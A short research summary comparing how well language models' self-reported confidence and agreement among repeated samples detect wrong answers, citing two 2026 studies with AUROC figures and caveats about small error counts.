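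Asking a model how confident it is may detect its errors better than sampling extra answers, but results differ between models. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement among three extra answers had an AUROC of 0.77 for a DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet, while stated confidence had 0.92 and 0.96. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These scores are imprecise because there were so few errors, and rewording the request for a confidence score also changed them.

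*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found a different result for a small model that runs on a user's own device. No signal from a single answer, including stated confidence, was reliable across tasks, but comparing five samples helped modestly on reasoning problems. In Ding's comparison on 50 science questions, agreement correlated slightly better with correctness than stated confidence did, but the difference was well within the margin of error.
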